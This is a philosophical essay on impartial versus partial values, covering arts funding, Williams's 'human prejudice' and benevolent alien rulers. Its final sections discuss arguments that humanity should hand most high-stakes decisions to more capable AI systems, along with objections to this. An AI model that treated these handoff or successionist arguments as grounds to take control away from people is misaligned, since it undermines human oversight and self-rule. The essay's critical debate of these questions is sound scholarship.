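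Dworkin concluded that we should consider what a culture makes it possible to enjoy, not only what people enjoy now. He compared the structure of a culture to a language. Someone can write a comic novel, or a novel that mocks comic novels, only because the form exists and readers understand it. Dworkin thought justice requires citizens to leave this inherited structure "at least as rich as we found it". He therefore thought the state should support diversity and innovation in general rather than pick out the finest works. He preferred broad measures such as tax relief on donations, with extra help for forms of art that are too expensive to survive in the market.

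The argument is for giving later generations more to choose from, whether they prefer opera or football, so it does not require anyone to judge opera better. But it gives little reason to protect individual works. If the Mona Lisa burned, people would still understand what a portrait is and have thousands of other Renaissance paintings, so the structure of the culture would hardly change. Preserving the last workshop that knew how to make a certain kind of stained glass might do more for that structure than preserving another hundred windows.

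Dworkin also probably did not avoid judging what is excellent. If a culture lost opera and gained ten new kinds of video game, we would have to count the possibilities or judge their value to decide whether it had become richer. Counting seems arbitrary, because we can divide either form into as many kinds as we like, and Dworkin wanted the state to avoid judging their value. Harry Brighouse made an objection of this sort in 1995.

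### The perfectionist reply

A perfectionist can accept that the state is making such judgments. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments should help people to lead worthwhile lives, and can do so without forcing anyone to live in a particular way. For example, a state can honour composers and give grants to theatres without requiring anyone to attend. Thomas Nagel also thought that even an egalitarian society should support some things because they are excellent.

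A citizen who never goes to the opera still has to pay the tax that subsidizes it. Raz can answer that people pay for many policies they disagree with, including wars, and that a government which never acted on a disputed judgment could do very little. Rawls's comparison with religion is harder to answer. If a parliament may fund an opera house because opera is excellent, it is unclear why it may not also fund a church because the church's religion is true. A perfectionist could reply that a church, unlike an opera house, asks for belief and obedience. That seems a real difference, although it is less clear when the state repairs a cathedral where people still worship.

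Raz's position also leaves open how much to spend on art. A minister who believes great art is valuable for its own sake still has to compare it with clinics and schools, and may find some of these goods incommensurable.

### A chapel or a clinic

Suppose a minister has £10 million. She can restore the frescoes in a remote chapel or open a clinic that would produce 100 units of welfare. According to a survey, the restoration is worth 40 units in total to the people who care about it. If she counts beauty only through people's preferences, she should open the clinic. If she thinks the frescoes are also worth 70 units for their own sake, the restoration scores 110 and she should choose it. She reasons impartially in both cases, but in the second she counts beauty itself as a value, as Moore did.

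Under Eisenhower's ranking she would have to open the clinic if it would save even one life, although the restoration scores higher. This overrides an impartial calculation in favour of human life, not beauty. The Hague Convention can look more favourable to beauty, since a commander may have to spare a monument even when he thinks attacking it would do slightly more good. But if the reason for the rule is that commanders under fire judge badly, following it probably does the most good overall, and it resembles the secondary principles Mill recommended. The rule would be a real override only if commanders should follow it even when breaking it would clearly do more good, with the monument's value already counted.

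Now suppose that the frescoes are worth only 30 units for their own sake, so that the restoration scores 70 and the clinic 100. The minister then faces the same question. A perfectionist who says that the minister may still restore the chapel, after counting the full value of both projects, is claiming that beauty overrides impartial reasoning. Raz's argument does not support that claim, because it gives the state a reason to count excellence but not to choose it when something else would do more good.

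The claim is also harder for a minister to defend than for a private donor to a museum. A donor can say that the money is hers and that art is part of what she lives for. The minister is spending other people's money, and a government has no ground project of its own to protect. Its citizens may be deeply attached to the chapel, but the 40 units already include that attachment. If the minister loves the frescoes more than they do, she can give her own money to the restoration.

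## What did Williams say about benevolent rulers more capable than we are?

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in 2002, Williams imagined visitors from another planet who are kinder and wiser than any human government and intend to put our societies in order. An impartial reasoner seems bound to welcome them if they are as good as they appear. Williams asked whether anyone could have good grounds for refusing their rule.

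The aliens appear only in the last few pages. Most of the essay defends nearly everyone's habit of giving human beings special consideration because they are human. Singer and others call this *speciesism*, to liken it to racism and sexism. Williams called it the *human prejudice*, ironically, because he did not think it was a prejudice. He had to answer the charge of bias first, because if the habit is only a bias, people who resist wise and kindly aliens in the name of humanity have no case.

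### No test for humanity to pass

Renaissance writers disagreed about whether human beings were splendid or wretched. Petrarch's followers celebrated human dignity, while Luther thought we had fallen so far that we could do nothing about it by ourselves. Williams points out that nearly all the writers of the period still agreed that our condition had absolute importance, meaning that it mattered enormously to the universe as such, or to God.

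Few people now believe that the universe takes a special interest in us. Williams thought that some who reject this belief still assume we have some cosmic importance, but only a tiny amount. He suspected that Bertrand Russell assumed this when he wrote about the smallness of the earth and the pitiless expanses around it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, by contrast, said that the size of the universe impressed him much less than it did some of his friends.

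According to Williams, people who find human life absurd for this reason have confused failing a test with there being no test. A song that nobody entered in a competition hasn't failed in the way that a song that came last has. If there is no cosmic point of view, our activities can be important or unimportant only from some particular point of view, and ours is the only one we know of. So people who put human beings first may mean only that human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, not that they matter more from a cosmic point of view.

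This answers critics who think that favouring humans presupposes a flattering picture of the cosmos. It does not answer Singer, who has no such picture either. Nagel explains in The New York Review of Books that Singer treats Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human ability to care equally about the welfare of every creature that can feel. In an interview on the website Preposterous Universe, Singer denied that morality is one of the things the universe contains. He thinks it is objective because any being capable of reasoning could understand the moral reasons we have. Williams doubted that people have such reasons if no sound deliberation would move them, but this doubt rests on his argument about internal reasons, which requires more than the absence of a cosmic standard of value.

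Denying absolute importance also doesn't help the case for beauty. If nothing matters absolutely, Moore's beautiful empty world is not better, independently of anyone's point of view, than his heap of filth. A lover of mountains can say that they matter to her, and perhaps to nearly all of us, but not that they matter absolutely.

### "It's a human being"

Williams writes that when we hear human beings are trapped in a burning building, that fact alone moves us to send as much help as we can. Paul, the curator at the burning Louvre, knows little more about the unconscious visitor than that this is a human being trapped in a fire. So the human prejudice gives Paul a reason to save the visitor rather than the Mona Lisa. Williams is defending special concern for people, and nothing in the essay suggests that art should come before them.

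His critics object that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists and sexists have seldom offered race or sex by itself as a reason. At first they discriminated without feeling any need to explain, and when challenged, they made false, self-serving claims about intelligence or character. People who favour human beings, by contrast, do so openly and usually offer no further reason.

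He adds that the obvious further reasons would not help. Only human beings have literatures and technologies that build on earlier ones, but it is hard to see why this should settle whether we may eat pigs. It would if it were simply better for culture to flourish than for pigs to live as they do, but "simply better" again assumes absolute importance. Williams suggests that if there were an absolute measure of how amazing a species is, insects might rank very high.

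Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, attacked this argument in a 2010 chapter on what we would owe to enhanced beings. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, observes that advocates of genetic enhancement have a stake in the question because they tend to think that belonging to our species makes no moral difference. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu's objections. Savulescu says that racists could stop relying on bad science and treat race as a basic reason, just as humanists treat being human. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that Williams conceded that the difference between them does not prove the human prejudice acceptable.

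Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's objection still has force. A man who says "they aren't white, and that's all there is to it" is no better than one who cites bogus skull measurements. Favouring humans may be more defensible than racism, but not because we do it without giving further reasons.

### What would we use instead?

Singer would replace the species with *personhood*. He approvingly cites Michael Tooley's definition of persons as self-aware beings who can see themselves as continuing over time. Williams notes that we would then have to apply the test to each individual separately. An embryo is not yet a person, and someone with very severe dementia is what Tooley calls an "ex-person".

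Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. If it is relevant because we value it, then being human should be relevant too, since we also value human beings. If it is relevant because a world with self-aware creatures is simply better, the answer again relies on a cosmic point of view. Singer answers instead that persons can suffer in special ways. For example, a woman may dread a test result for weeks, while her dog doesn't worry about its own. This answer doesn't need a cosmic point of view, but it makes personhood matter only because suffering does.

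The best argument for treating species membership as morally relevant concerns people who would do badly on any test of mental powers. In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya argues that some of our reasons for caring about people do not extend to other animals, and that people also have rights against us that animals lack. His view is consistent with the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a test of mental powers, as some defenders of such tests admit. Grau quotes Savulescu as saying that, on one version of his theory, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", a conclusion that many people would give up the theory to avoid.

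But the argument from disability may not depend on species membership either. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, but also doubts that most of us are speciesists. He thinks we are *modal personists*, who give weight to the fact that an individual could have been a person, even if it is not one and never will be. A child born with severe brain damage could have been a person, unlike a mouse. Kagan isn't confident that this view is defensible. If it is, it protects disabled people without favouring humans over intelligent aliens, who are already persons. Someone could therefore accept everything Setiya says about disability and still have no reason to prefer a human government to a better alien one.

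Savulescu also says that species membership is arbitrary, since it amounts to an ability to interbreed or a certain set of chromosomes. He imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon rather than carbon. We would probably be astonished for a week and then go on much as before, so he concludes that species can't be what we care about.

Grau replies that the example shows only that the biologist's definition doesn't matter to us. The term "human being", as we use it in moral thought, is much older than genetics, and our silicon neighbours would still count as human beings. He also cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's 1978 point that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no thoughts or feelings, so a test of mental powers can't easily explain why we treat it with respect. Savulescu had also appealed to practice, arguing that we reveal what we value when we remove feeding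 tubes from people who will never regain consciousness. That is weak evidence, because a family may remove a tube out of love.

Grau's reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it leaves unsettled who else could count as human. If the silicon neighbours count because they share our life, then sharing our life matters more than ancestry. Aliens who had lived among us for several generations, worked in our hospitals and sung in our choirs might come to count as well. Loyalty to those who already count is no basis for deciding whether to include anyone else.

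Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics such as Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and she connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. The connection is helpful because Williams does not propose a rule such as "humans first", though a reader who expects a theory may think he does. He says explicitly that we have good reason to extend our sympathies to other animals, and notes that we even call this being "humane". He objects to people who think our concern for animals needs a justification from outside human life.

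### The observer who takes on all suffering

Utilitarians often explain what is wrong with our ordinary sympathies by comparing us with an *ideal observer*, an imagined all-knowing, impartial judge whose reactions determine what is good. In 1952, Roderick Firth described his version as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In many utilitarian versions, the observer is benevolent instead of dispassionate. We care less about suffering when it is far away or happens to strangers or other species, but he takes on all suffering equally, and on this view we should try to act as he would want.

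Williams considers the simplest version, in which the observer wants as little suffering as possible. Much of what he observes will be animals hurting other animals, so it seems we should police nature and protect the gazelle from the lion. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams finds this reply unconvincing because he thinks most of us reject the idea for a more basic reason, which is that it is crazy and gets our relation to nature wrong. His objection won't move people who accept that we should police nature. Grau quotes McMahan, who wrote in 2010 that he was inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

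Williams then asks what it would be like to take on every creature's suffering at this moment. He thinks even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare. If we got an adequate idea of this suffering and let it guide us, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is not a defect, because we need it to stay sane.

Singer and Savulescu both answered that this applies only to *negative utilitarianism*, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. Singer has never held that view. He used to count satisfied preferences as well as frustrated ones, and *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) defends a theory that counts pleasure as well as pain. Singer thought only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted the good things in life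 to want to destroy the planet.

Suppose the planet contains 150 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. If only suffering counts, the planet scores −100 and an empty one scores 0, so the observer should prefer the empty one. If happiness counts too, the planet scores 50 and he should leave it alone. But with 160 units of suffering, the planet would score −10, and an observer who counts both would also prefer the empty one. Savulescu accepts this implication. It is not obvious which figures are closer to the truth if we include every wild animal, since a great many starve or are eaten soon after birth. The reply therefore doesn't rule out annihilation, but makes it depend on the facts.

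Grau thinks Williams chose the simplest version because he believed his point applied to all of them. An observer anything like us would be in such torment that adding the world's pleasures would hardly console him. Grau compares this observer with Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Alyosha's brother Ivan asks whether he would agree to make mankind happy if it required torturing one small child, and Alyosha says he would not. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that already exists.

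He makes a good case that the exercise would drive us mad, but it is less clear why this should discredit the utilitarian's conclusions. A surgeon who felt the pain of every patient on the waiting list could not operate. Without feeling it, she can still give each patient's pain equal weight when she decides whom to treat first, and she will probably decide better. Savulescu pointed out that Singer manages to exist while trying, however imperfectly, to care about all suffering. Grau rightly replies that recognising a duty to care equally is not the same as caring equally, but impartial reasoning requires only that we give everyone's suffering equal weight in the decision.

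Williams's argument damages one way of defending impartiality. If a utilitarian says that we already feel compassion, and that we would see what to do if we felt it for everyone at once, Williams can reply that nobody who felt this could do anything sensible. Utilitarians who appeal to reason instead, as Sidgwick did and as Singer and de Lazari-Radek do, can give up the idea of an observer who feels compassion for everyone and still keep their theory.

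### The visitors who disgust us

Williams then turns to aliens, and first sets aside the easy cases. If the aliens want to eat us, it would be mad to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. If they want to help us in ways that we recognise as help, we should let them. He thinks films usually avoid harder cases by making the hostile aliens slimy or metallic and the friendly ones furry or cute.

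He then describes two harder cases. In one, the visitors are disgusting, but Williams never claims that they would govern us well. The other has visitors who would, and he describes them as "moderately good-looking". Readers often merge the two cases. For example, the university teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* mention "superior but disgusting visitors from outer space".

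| | The disgusting visitors | The managers |
|---|---|---|
| Character | benevolent | benevolent, reasonable, experienced at keeping the peace |
| Appearance | unforgettably disgusting | moderately good-looking |
| What they want | to live closely with us, and perhaps to make the world more disgusting | to remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities |
| The likely objection | the world would be uglier | we would lose our identity and our autonomy |

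The disgusting visitors have faces that seem to seethe with worms. If we wait to find out what they are doing, we learn that they are kind and just want to live with us, "rather closely". Williams expects some philosopher to explain that their kindness is morally significant and their appearance is not. He then asks what we should think if they also aim, without aggression, to make the world "more, as we would put it, disgusting".

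A welfarist can count our disgust as a harm to us, but must also count what the visitors gain. Suppose covering the hills with slime would take two units of welfare from each of eight billion people and give one unit to each of twenty billion visitors. The loss is 16 billion units and the gain is 20 billion, so an impartial reasoner who counts only welfare should let them do it. A follower of Moore might hope to change the result by subtracting something for the lost beauty of the hills. But the visitors may find slime lovely and rose gardens revolting, and Williams's phrase "as we would put it" suggests that he saw this difficulty. If nothing has absolute importance, there may be no further fact about whether we or the visitors have better taste.

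The objection must therefore be that the world would become disgusting to *us*. This is an intelligible objection. People who love a valley can fight a plan to flood it without claiming that every rational being would prefer the valley to the reservoir.

Deciding how much the objection weighs is harder. People have often felt disgust at foreigners and at disabled or disfigured people, and have used it to excuse treating them terribly. We should be very suspicious of a feeling that makes us want to shut out kind neighbours because of their faces. If the visitors' planet had died and they would die too unless they landed here, I doubt many of us would think the worms were a good enough reason to turn them away.

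Their plan for the hills is a better reason to refuse, because we could object to the same plan from visitors who looked like film stars. Even then we might not need to give up their friendship. Williams suggests that we might be too different from them to share a life, and that it could be best to agree not to attack each other and to live some distance apart. If they could have their slime on an empty planet and lose little by it, we would surely be permitted to keep our hills. The case of the teacher who broke a minor promise to protect a fresco supported about as much. Williams asks what we should make of the visitors' proposal, then moves on to the managers without saying what we should do.

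### The visitors who govern well

The managers have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They have learned from experience that too much pride in one's species, or even too much cultural autonomy, leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural and other peculiarities.

The objection to the managers isn't aesthetic, because many people would still object if everything the managers removed were replaced with something more beautiful. If they replaced our national anthems with better music, someone who cared only about beauty should be delighted, but many people would still feel that they had lost something that was theirs. Similarly, a Basque speaker whose grandchildren know only Spanish may grieve for her language without believing that Basque poetry is better. The case of the disgusting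 visitors is the reverse, since they could leave every custom alone and still ruin the beauty of the hills.

According to Grau, Savulescu treats the managers as if they would remove only our prejudice in favour of our own species, and does not seem to find the brainwashing objectionable. This makes the brainwashing too easy to accept, since many people would take a painless treatment that removed only racial hatred. Williams included cultural peculiarities because they are harder to give up and many of them do no obvious harm.

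He also writes that the managers *will* do this, and never mentions them asking us first. If every adult were free to decline the treatment, an objection based on autonomy would lose most of its force, but one based on identity might not. A culture can disappear through its members' free choices, as a language does when parents stop speaking it to their children. Someone who wants to resist the managers should therefore decide whether she thinks that nobody has the right to change us without our consent, or that our way of life ought to continue even if most people would freely exchange it for a more peaceful one.

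### Collaborators and resisters

Williams predicts that people would divide into *collaborators*, who accept the managers' programme on principle, and *resisters*, who oppose it under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He expects the utilitarians to collaborate. The word "collaborators" is loaded, since it makes most readers think of occupied France. Someone who welcomed the end of war might prefer to call herself a reformer.

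The main lesson he draws is that the resisters' banner makes an ethical appeal. A Basque separatist who appeals to Basque identity is appealing to loyalty to one's people, which other peoples can also feel towards their own, rather than claiming that "Basque" is a term of praise. Resisters would likewise be appealing to loyalty to one's species. Williams thinks we already have this concept, and that it explains why we give special consideration to human beings without checking their mental powers one by one. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can argue with us on behalf of its own kind. The only question we face about pigs is how we should treat them, whereas aliens could ask how we and they should treat each other.

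This seems right as an account of what resisters would be saying. It shows that their position is coherent but, as Williams admits, not that it is good. He warns that loyalty to a group often comes with coercive rhetoric, lies about differences and "sheer violence". He also grants that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals, because some of these faults also appear in how we express loyalty to our own kind.

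He also notices that many people approve of group loyalty, up to a point, in subordinate groups but oppose it in dominant ones. For example, they admire a small nation for defending its language but distrust a large one that celebrates its own. Williams leaves open why this is. If the difference is justified, the human prejudice could be a poor excuse for factory farming, because we dominate the other animals, but a respectable reason to resist the managers, because they would dominate us.

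Savulescu objects that Williams's defence of the human prejudice depends on his theory that all reasons are internal. Grau replies that showing the theory to be false wouldn't settle the dispute, because if some reasons apply to people whatever they care about, one of them might be a reason to care about human beings. The reply is fair, though a critic could still ask for an argument that such a reason exists.

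### "Which side are you on?"

Williams then argues that the collaborators can't rely on peculiarly human values, since those are what the managers want to change. They will instead appeal to principles that any rational being could share. We might not be able to work out from such principles how to share a life with aliens. But if we do have to live together, our prejudices may be wrong by those principles, in which case the collaborators are right by their own standards.

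Williams thinks something worse might follow if the aliens study our history and conclude that we will never improve, and that this part of the universe will remain a bad place until someone removes us. Most of us would fight. He does not claim that wise aliens would reach this conclusion, or that someone with universal principles would have to agree with it. But he can't see how such a person could be sure that her reluctance to agree was not just another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left to ask then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

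Singer answered that we should reject the instinct to stand by our tribe or species and say, as Grau quotes him, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide there was no alternative to removing us, but he would accept our removal if it really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery. Grau disagrees with this answer but admires its candour.

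Savulescu answers less directly, arguing that self-interest can give people reasons of its own, so they might rationally resist even if morality told them to give way. This resembles Dorsey's view that someone can have most reason to do wrong. Grau objects that Savulescu changes the subject, because Williams asked whether universal morality could justify resistance, and Savulescu answers that we can resist by setting morality aside. Savulescu also writes that "we might have reason to save or create such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

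I think Grau is right about Savulescu, but that Williams makes the choice too stark. Someone with universal principles can resist the killers without any loyalty to her species. She may hold, for example, that nobody may kill an innocent person to improve the world, and she can expect decent aliens to understand that. If the aliens had come instead to remove a peaceful, intelligent species on Mars that had nothing to do with us, most of us would still think it an atrocity. So we don't need loyalty to our own kind to explain why killing us would be wrong. Williams's challenge works best against people who, like Singer, would accept any killing that led to a better total, and Singer has already said that he accepts the result.

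The challenge also depends on our knowing that the aliens are benevolent and correct. Williams can stipulate this in a story, but we couldn't assume it of real newcomers, including AI systems. A collaborator who agreed with Singer in principle might still resist in practice, because she would need extraordinary evidence that a better world required her death.

Loyalty to humanity is needed more in the managers' case, where nobody dies and the aliens take only some of our peculiarities. A universal principle against killing doesn't apply there. A principle of consent might help, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks our way of life should survive even if most people would willingly give it up. She needs something like Williams's loyalty, and she needs to know how much weight to give it. Williams doesn't tell her, and Grau says he is not trying to settle when being human should count or how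 much.

Suppose that wars kill 100,000 people a year and that the managers would end them all. If we had to give up only a few anthems and some border ceremonies in return, refusing would be frivolous. If we had to give up every language but one and our ability to disagree with the managers, many people would hesitate, and some would refuse outright. Even then, loyalty to humanity would not count only in favor of resisting, because the people who would die in next year's wars are human beings too.

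## Do these arguments give a reason to keep control from a more capable AI system?

Williams invented the managers to test people's principles, but some people now want to put something like them in charge. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, a step he calls *handoff*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

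### The impartial case for handoff

Adelstein expects future AI systems to surpass humans in virtue, judgment and speed. Evolution did not shape humans to be moral, but developers can train a system to be honest and compassionate, and he sees no obvious limit to how much they could improve these traits. A far more intelligent system would also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide the resources of space. And technology may soon change too fast for people to make the necessary decisions in time.

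He wants these systems to be *reflective*, meaning that good moral arguments can change their values. A system that simply preserved today's values would preserve our mistakes. He thinks, for example, that almost all sentient beings are wild animals, yet most human decisions ignore them, because most people have never thought about the matter. Before handing over, he would look for six things:

1. Strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. They might behave well even when they could get away with behaving badly, or researchers might learn to read their motives directly.
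2. A talent for philosophy, with a real interest in moral truth and a willingness to disagree with us.
3. Openness to changing their values later, instead of fixing the ones they start with.
4. Stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
5. Enough intelligence for the decisions we give them, and immense superiority to us before they take over most decisions.
6. A good record on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the largest decisions in consultation with them.

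The handoff could be gradual. One route he favours is to give political rights to *digital minds*, AI systems whose welfare matters morally. They could eventually become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions by ordinary democratic means.

He compares three possible futures. In an optimal world, people or AIs use resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral theories. In an unguided world, much like ours, they follow no particular theory. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the optimal. He expects reflective AIs to achieve the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise if there are none. He expects the unguided world if people stay in charge.

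The values fall so steeply because plausible moral theories conflict over how to use vast resources. According to *totalism*, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. According to *critical-level* theories, adding a happy life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level. Suppose a civilisation creates a trillion people with 2 units of welfare each, and the critical level is 5. The result is worth plus 2 trillion units under totalism and minus 3 trillion under the critical-level theory. A civilisation that followed the wrong theory could therefore make the world worse by filling the galaxy with people.

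These guesses strongly favour handoff, but the case also depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose keeping control is worth 1 and a successful handoff is worth 100. If a failed handoff is worth 0, handing over is the better bet if the chance of success is above 1%. If a failed handoff is worth -100, the chance must be above 50.5%. An impartial reasoner could therefore accept everything Adelstein says about the three futures and still refuse to hand over for a long time. Adelstein agrees that giving control to a system with the wrong aims would be extremely bad, which is why he sets the six conditions.

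### What he says to people who would rather keep control

We could keep the final decision and treat a wise AI as an adviser. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if the adviser's judgment is better than ours, our vetoes will mostly replace good decisions with bad ones. He compares this to giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. He also expects people to ignore moral advice when it is most important, since people who decide that eating meat is wrong seldom stop eating it. The chess comparison is of limited help because citizens and their adviser may disagree about what to aim for, whereas Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate.

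Handing control to an AI system would also seem to take away people's right to govern themselves. Adelstein answers that keeping control could wrong many more beings. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, and he thinks people might neglect those minds' interests or even let them suffer horribly. Losing a vote seems to him a small harm by comparison. He notes that we already hand decisions to elected representatives and keep children from voting. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results.

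Much of this argument depends on numbers. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that the interests of AI systems, individually or together, outweigh human interests. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, goes further, claiming that preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint. He would let even AIs that do not share our aims have some control over the future, just as we leave the future to children who may not share our values.

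Barnett's claim combines the question of how much an AI's welfare matters with the question of whether its values are a good guide to action. Impartial reasoning requires us to give equal weight to equal amounts of human and AI welfare, but not to treat every set of values as an equally good guide. We can count a fanatic's pain as fully as anyone's and still keep him out of government. Preferring human values is therefore not arbitrary if acting on them would do more good, although someone who reasons impartially has to show that it would. Barnett himself gives extra weight to people alive now, which he considers morally permissible but not required.

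Another worry is that we might not like what a reflective AI discovered. Adelstein imagines an environmentalist who cares about forests and would keep caring about them even if something else turned out to be objectively better. He points out that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, unless somebody fixes them permanently, and that we would be appalled if the ancient Egyptians had done that with theirs. He also suggests a bargain in which the solar system could be run according to current human values while AIs directed the rest of the universe. Most of what people care about happens near Earth, so both sides might get nearly everything they want.

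He adds that we have reason to pursue what we would want if we reflected well, just as a man has reason not to drink a liquid that he doesn't know is poisoned. But the man never wanted to be poisoned, so learning about the poison does not change his aim, and the same is true in Williams's example of the glass of petrol. Moral reflection, by contrast, might change the environmentalist's aims. If no sound deliberation could lead her from her present concerns to the new aims, Williams would say that the AI's discovery gives her no reason to pursue them, and Parfit would disagree.

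### Four kinds of objection

People may object to handing control to a more capable AI system for very different reasons. Someone who pictures a grey planet covered in data centres may object to the ugliness, but she may also be assuming that whatever built them cares about nobody. To separate these reasons, it helps to ask which objections would remain if we knew that the system was wise and good.

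| Kind of objection | What would be wrong with handoff | Does it remain if we know the system is wise and good? |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | The world would be ugly or empty of art | Yes, though such a system would also count beauty if beauty has final value |
| Loyalty | Humanity would no longer shape the future | Yes |
| Self-rule | People would not make the decisions that govern their lives | Yes |
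| Doubt | The system might not be benevolent, or might not stay so | No |

### Could an AI successor make and enjoy art?

In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Chakrabarti asks whether an impartial observer could object to a world without people because it would probably contain no art. He assumes that a universe containing only industrial production, economic optimisation and colonisation would not be valuable, and proposes that art is one thing that could give it value. He then asks whether a "Good Successor", a superintelligence that would be an acceptable heir to humanity, might make and enjoy art.

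He finds several reasons to doubt it. Human art probably developed partly because it helped people attract mates, teach the young and hold groups together, and a superintelligence might not need it for any of these. Art is also largely a way of communicating, but a single planet-sized mind might have nobody to communicate with, and a group of such minds could show one another their source code instead of writing ambiguous poems.

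On the other hand, a successor might have something like a drive for pleasure and create things for that reason alone. It might simulate its makers, much as we visit museums, or make beautiful objects to improve the lives of less advanced beings. Chakrabarti stresses how uncertain this is, but suspects that the human love of making things without a purpose may well carry over to a successor, because evolution tends to reuse powerful tools.

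It matters a great deal whether the successor could enjoy art as well as make it. A system with no experiences could fill a moon with symphonies that nobody would ever hear. On Moore's later view, these would have little or no value. A welfarist would object just as strongly, because nothing there would be good or bad for anyone. If the successor did have experiences and loved its own works, our complaint would be that its art was not to our taste, which is how many people already feel about much of the music that others love.

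The objection is also harder to defend if we assume that the system is wise. If beauty has final value, a wise system would already have counted it when deciding whether to cover a region of space with plain computing equipment. Someone who accepts that the system weighed beauty correctly cannot use the value of beauty to argue against its decision. She can only say that she loves that part of the sky as it is, regardless of the system's calculation.

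That is still a reason, and the offer of the solar system would not fully address it, because the stars we see at night lie outside the solar system. If AIs enclosed every star to collect its energy, the sky over Earth would gradually go dark. But only several thousand stars are visible to the naked eye, out of at least 100 billion in our galaxy. A benevolent system could leave all of them alone and give up less than a ten-millionth of the galaxy's stars.

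In a public letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) tries to give reasons for sparing humanity that do not depend on being human. One is that a few people in every few billion produce startlingly original ideas or works, while the rest sustain the civilisation that makes such works possible, and an AI might benefit from keeping a different kind of mind around. This gives human culture instrumental value to the AI, but only until the AI could do the same thing better. We would be safer if the AI also valued human culture for its own sake.

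### Loyalty and a generous offer

Williams's collaborators and resisters have begun to appear in real life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gradually gained momentum, and mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI godhead. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. Adelstein would rather have a worthy successor than permanent human rule, though he does not propose to get rid of anyone.

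Some recent writers on AI defend partiality in terms close to Williams's. According to *Eigenism* (2026), we are recognising a shared identity, not showing bias, when we favour our children, friends and communities, because our concern should depend on how closely we are connected to others. But connection is a matter of degree and can extend beyond our species. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) rejects the idea that a "view from nowhere" can settle who counts as a person, and describes people who form long relationships with AI companions. A family might treat an AI as an ancestor and feel obliged to protect it whether or not it can feel pain. Loyalty could then lead them to favour that AI over human strangers.

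Loyalty to humanity is also no guide to which humans to trust. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that arguments for distrusting what AIs would do with the universe tend to apply to other people too. Anyone who would prefer any human dictator to any AI needs a better reason than that the dictator is human.

Adelstein's bargain would meet many of a loyal person's demands. Unlike the managers' programme, it would let people keep their languages, anthems and border ceremonies. But it fits badly with his proposal to give digital minds the vote. If there were 10 billion people and 10 trillion digital minds, people would have about 0.1% of the votes, and the solar system would remain ours only as long as the majority kept the bargain. Unless we knew that the majority was good, we would need to get guarantees while we still had the power to demand them.

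Even if the solar system were secure, some people would feel a loss if humanity had no part in shaping the rest of the universe. That feeling seems too weak to justify letting billions of digital minds suffer. But it does not have to outweigh their suffering if people can learn to treat digital minds decently while keeping control, which Adelstein considers unlikely.

### The value of deciding for ourselves

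In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues that people should sometimes keep the final decision even if a correct answer is always available. He compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and has little reason to care whether a person or a machine made it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's, because the robot does not share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can.

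Adelstein also uses cancer as an example, saying that nobody thinks people who know nothing about it need a say in choosing treatments, and that most voters know very little about what they vote on. So the two men disagree about whether governing a society is more like diagnosing a disease or sentencing an offender. Some government decisions, such as setting the dose of a vaccine, are plainly like diagnosis. Deciding whether to allow assisted dying, or which languages schools should teach, seems closer to sentencing, because the decision also expresses how citizens stand towards one another.

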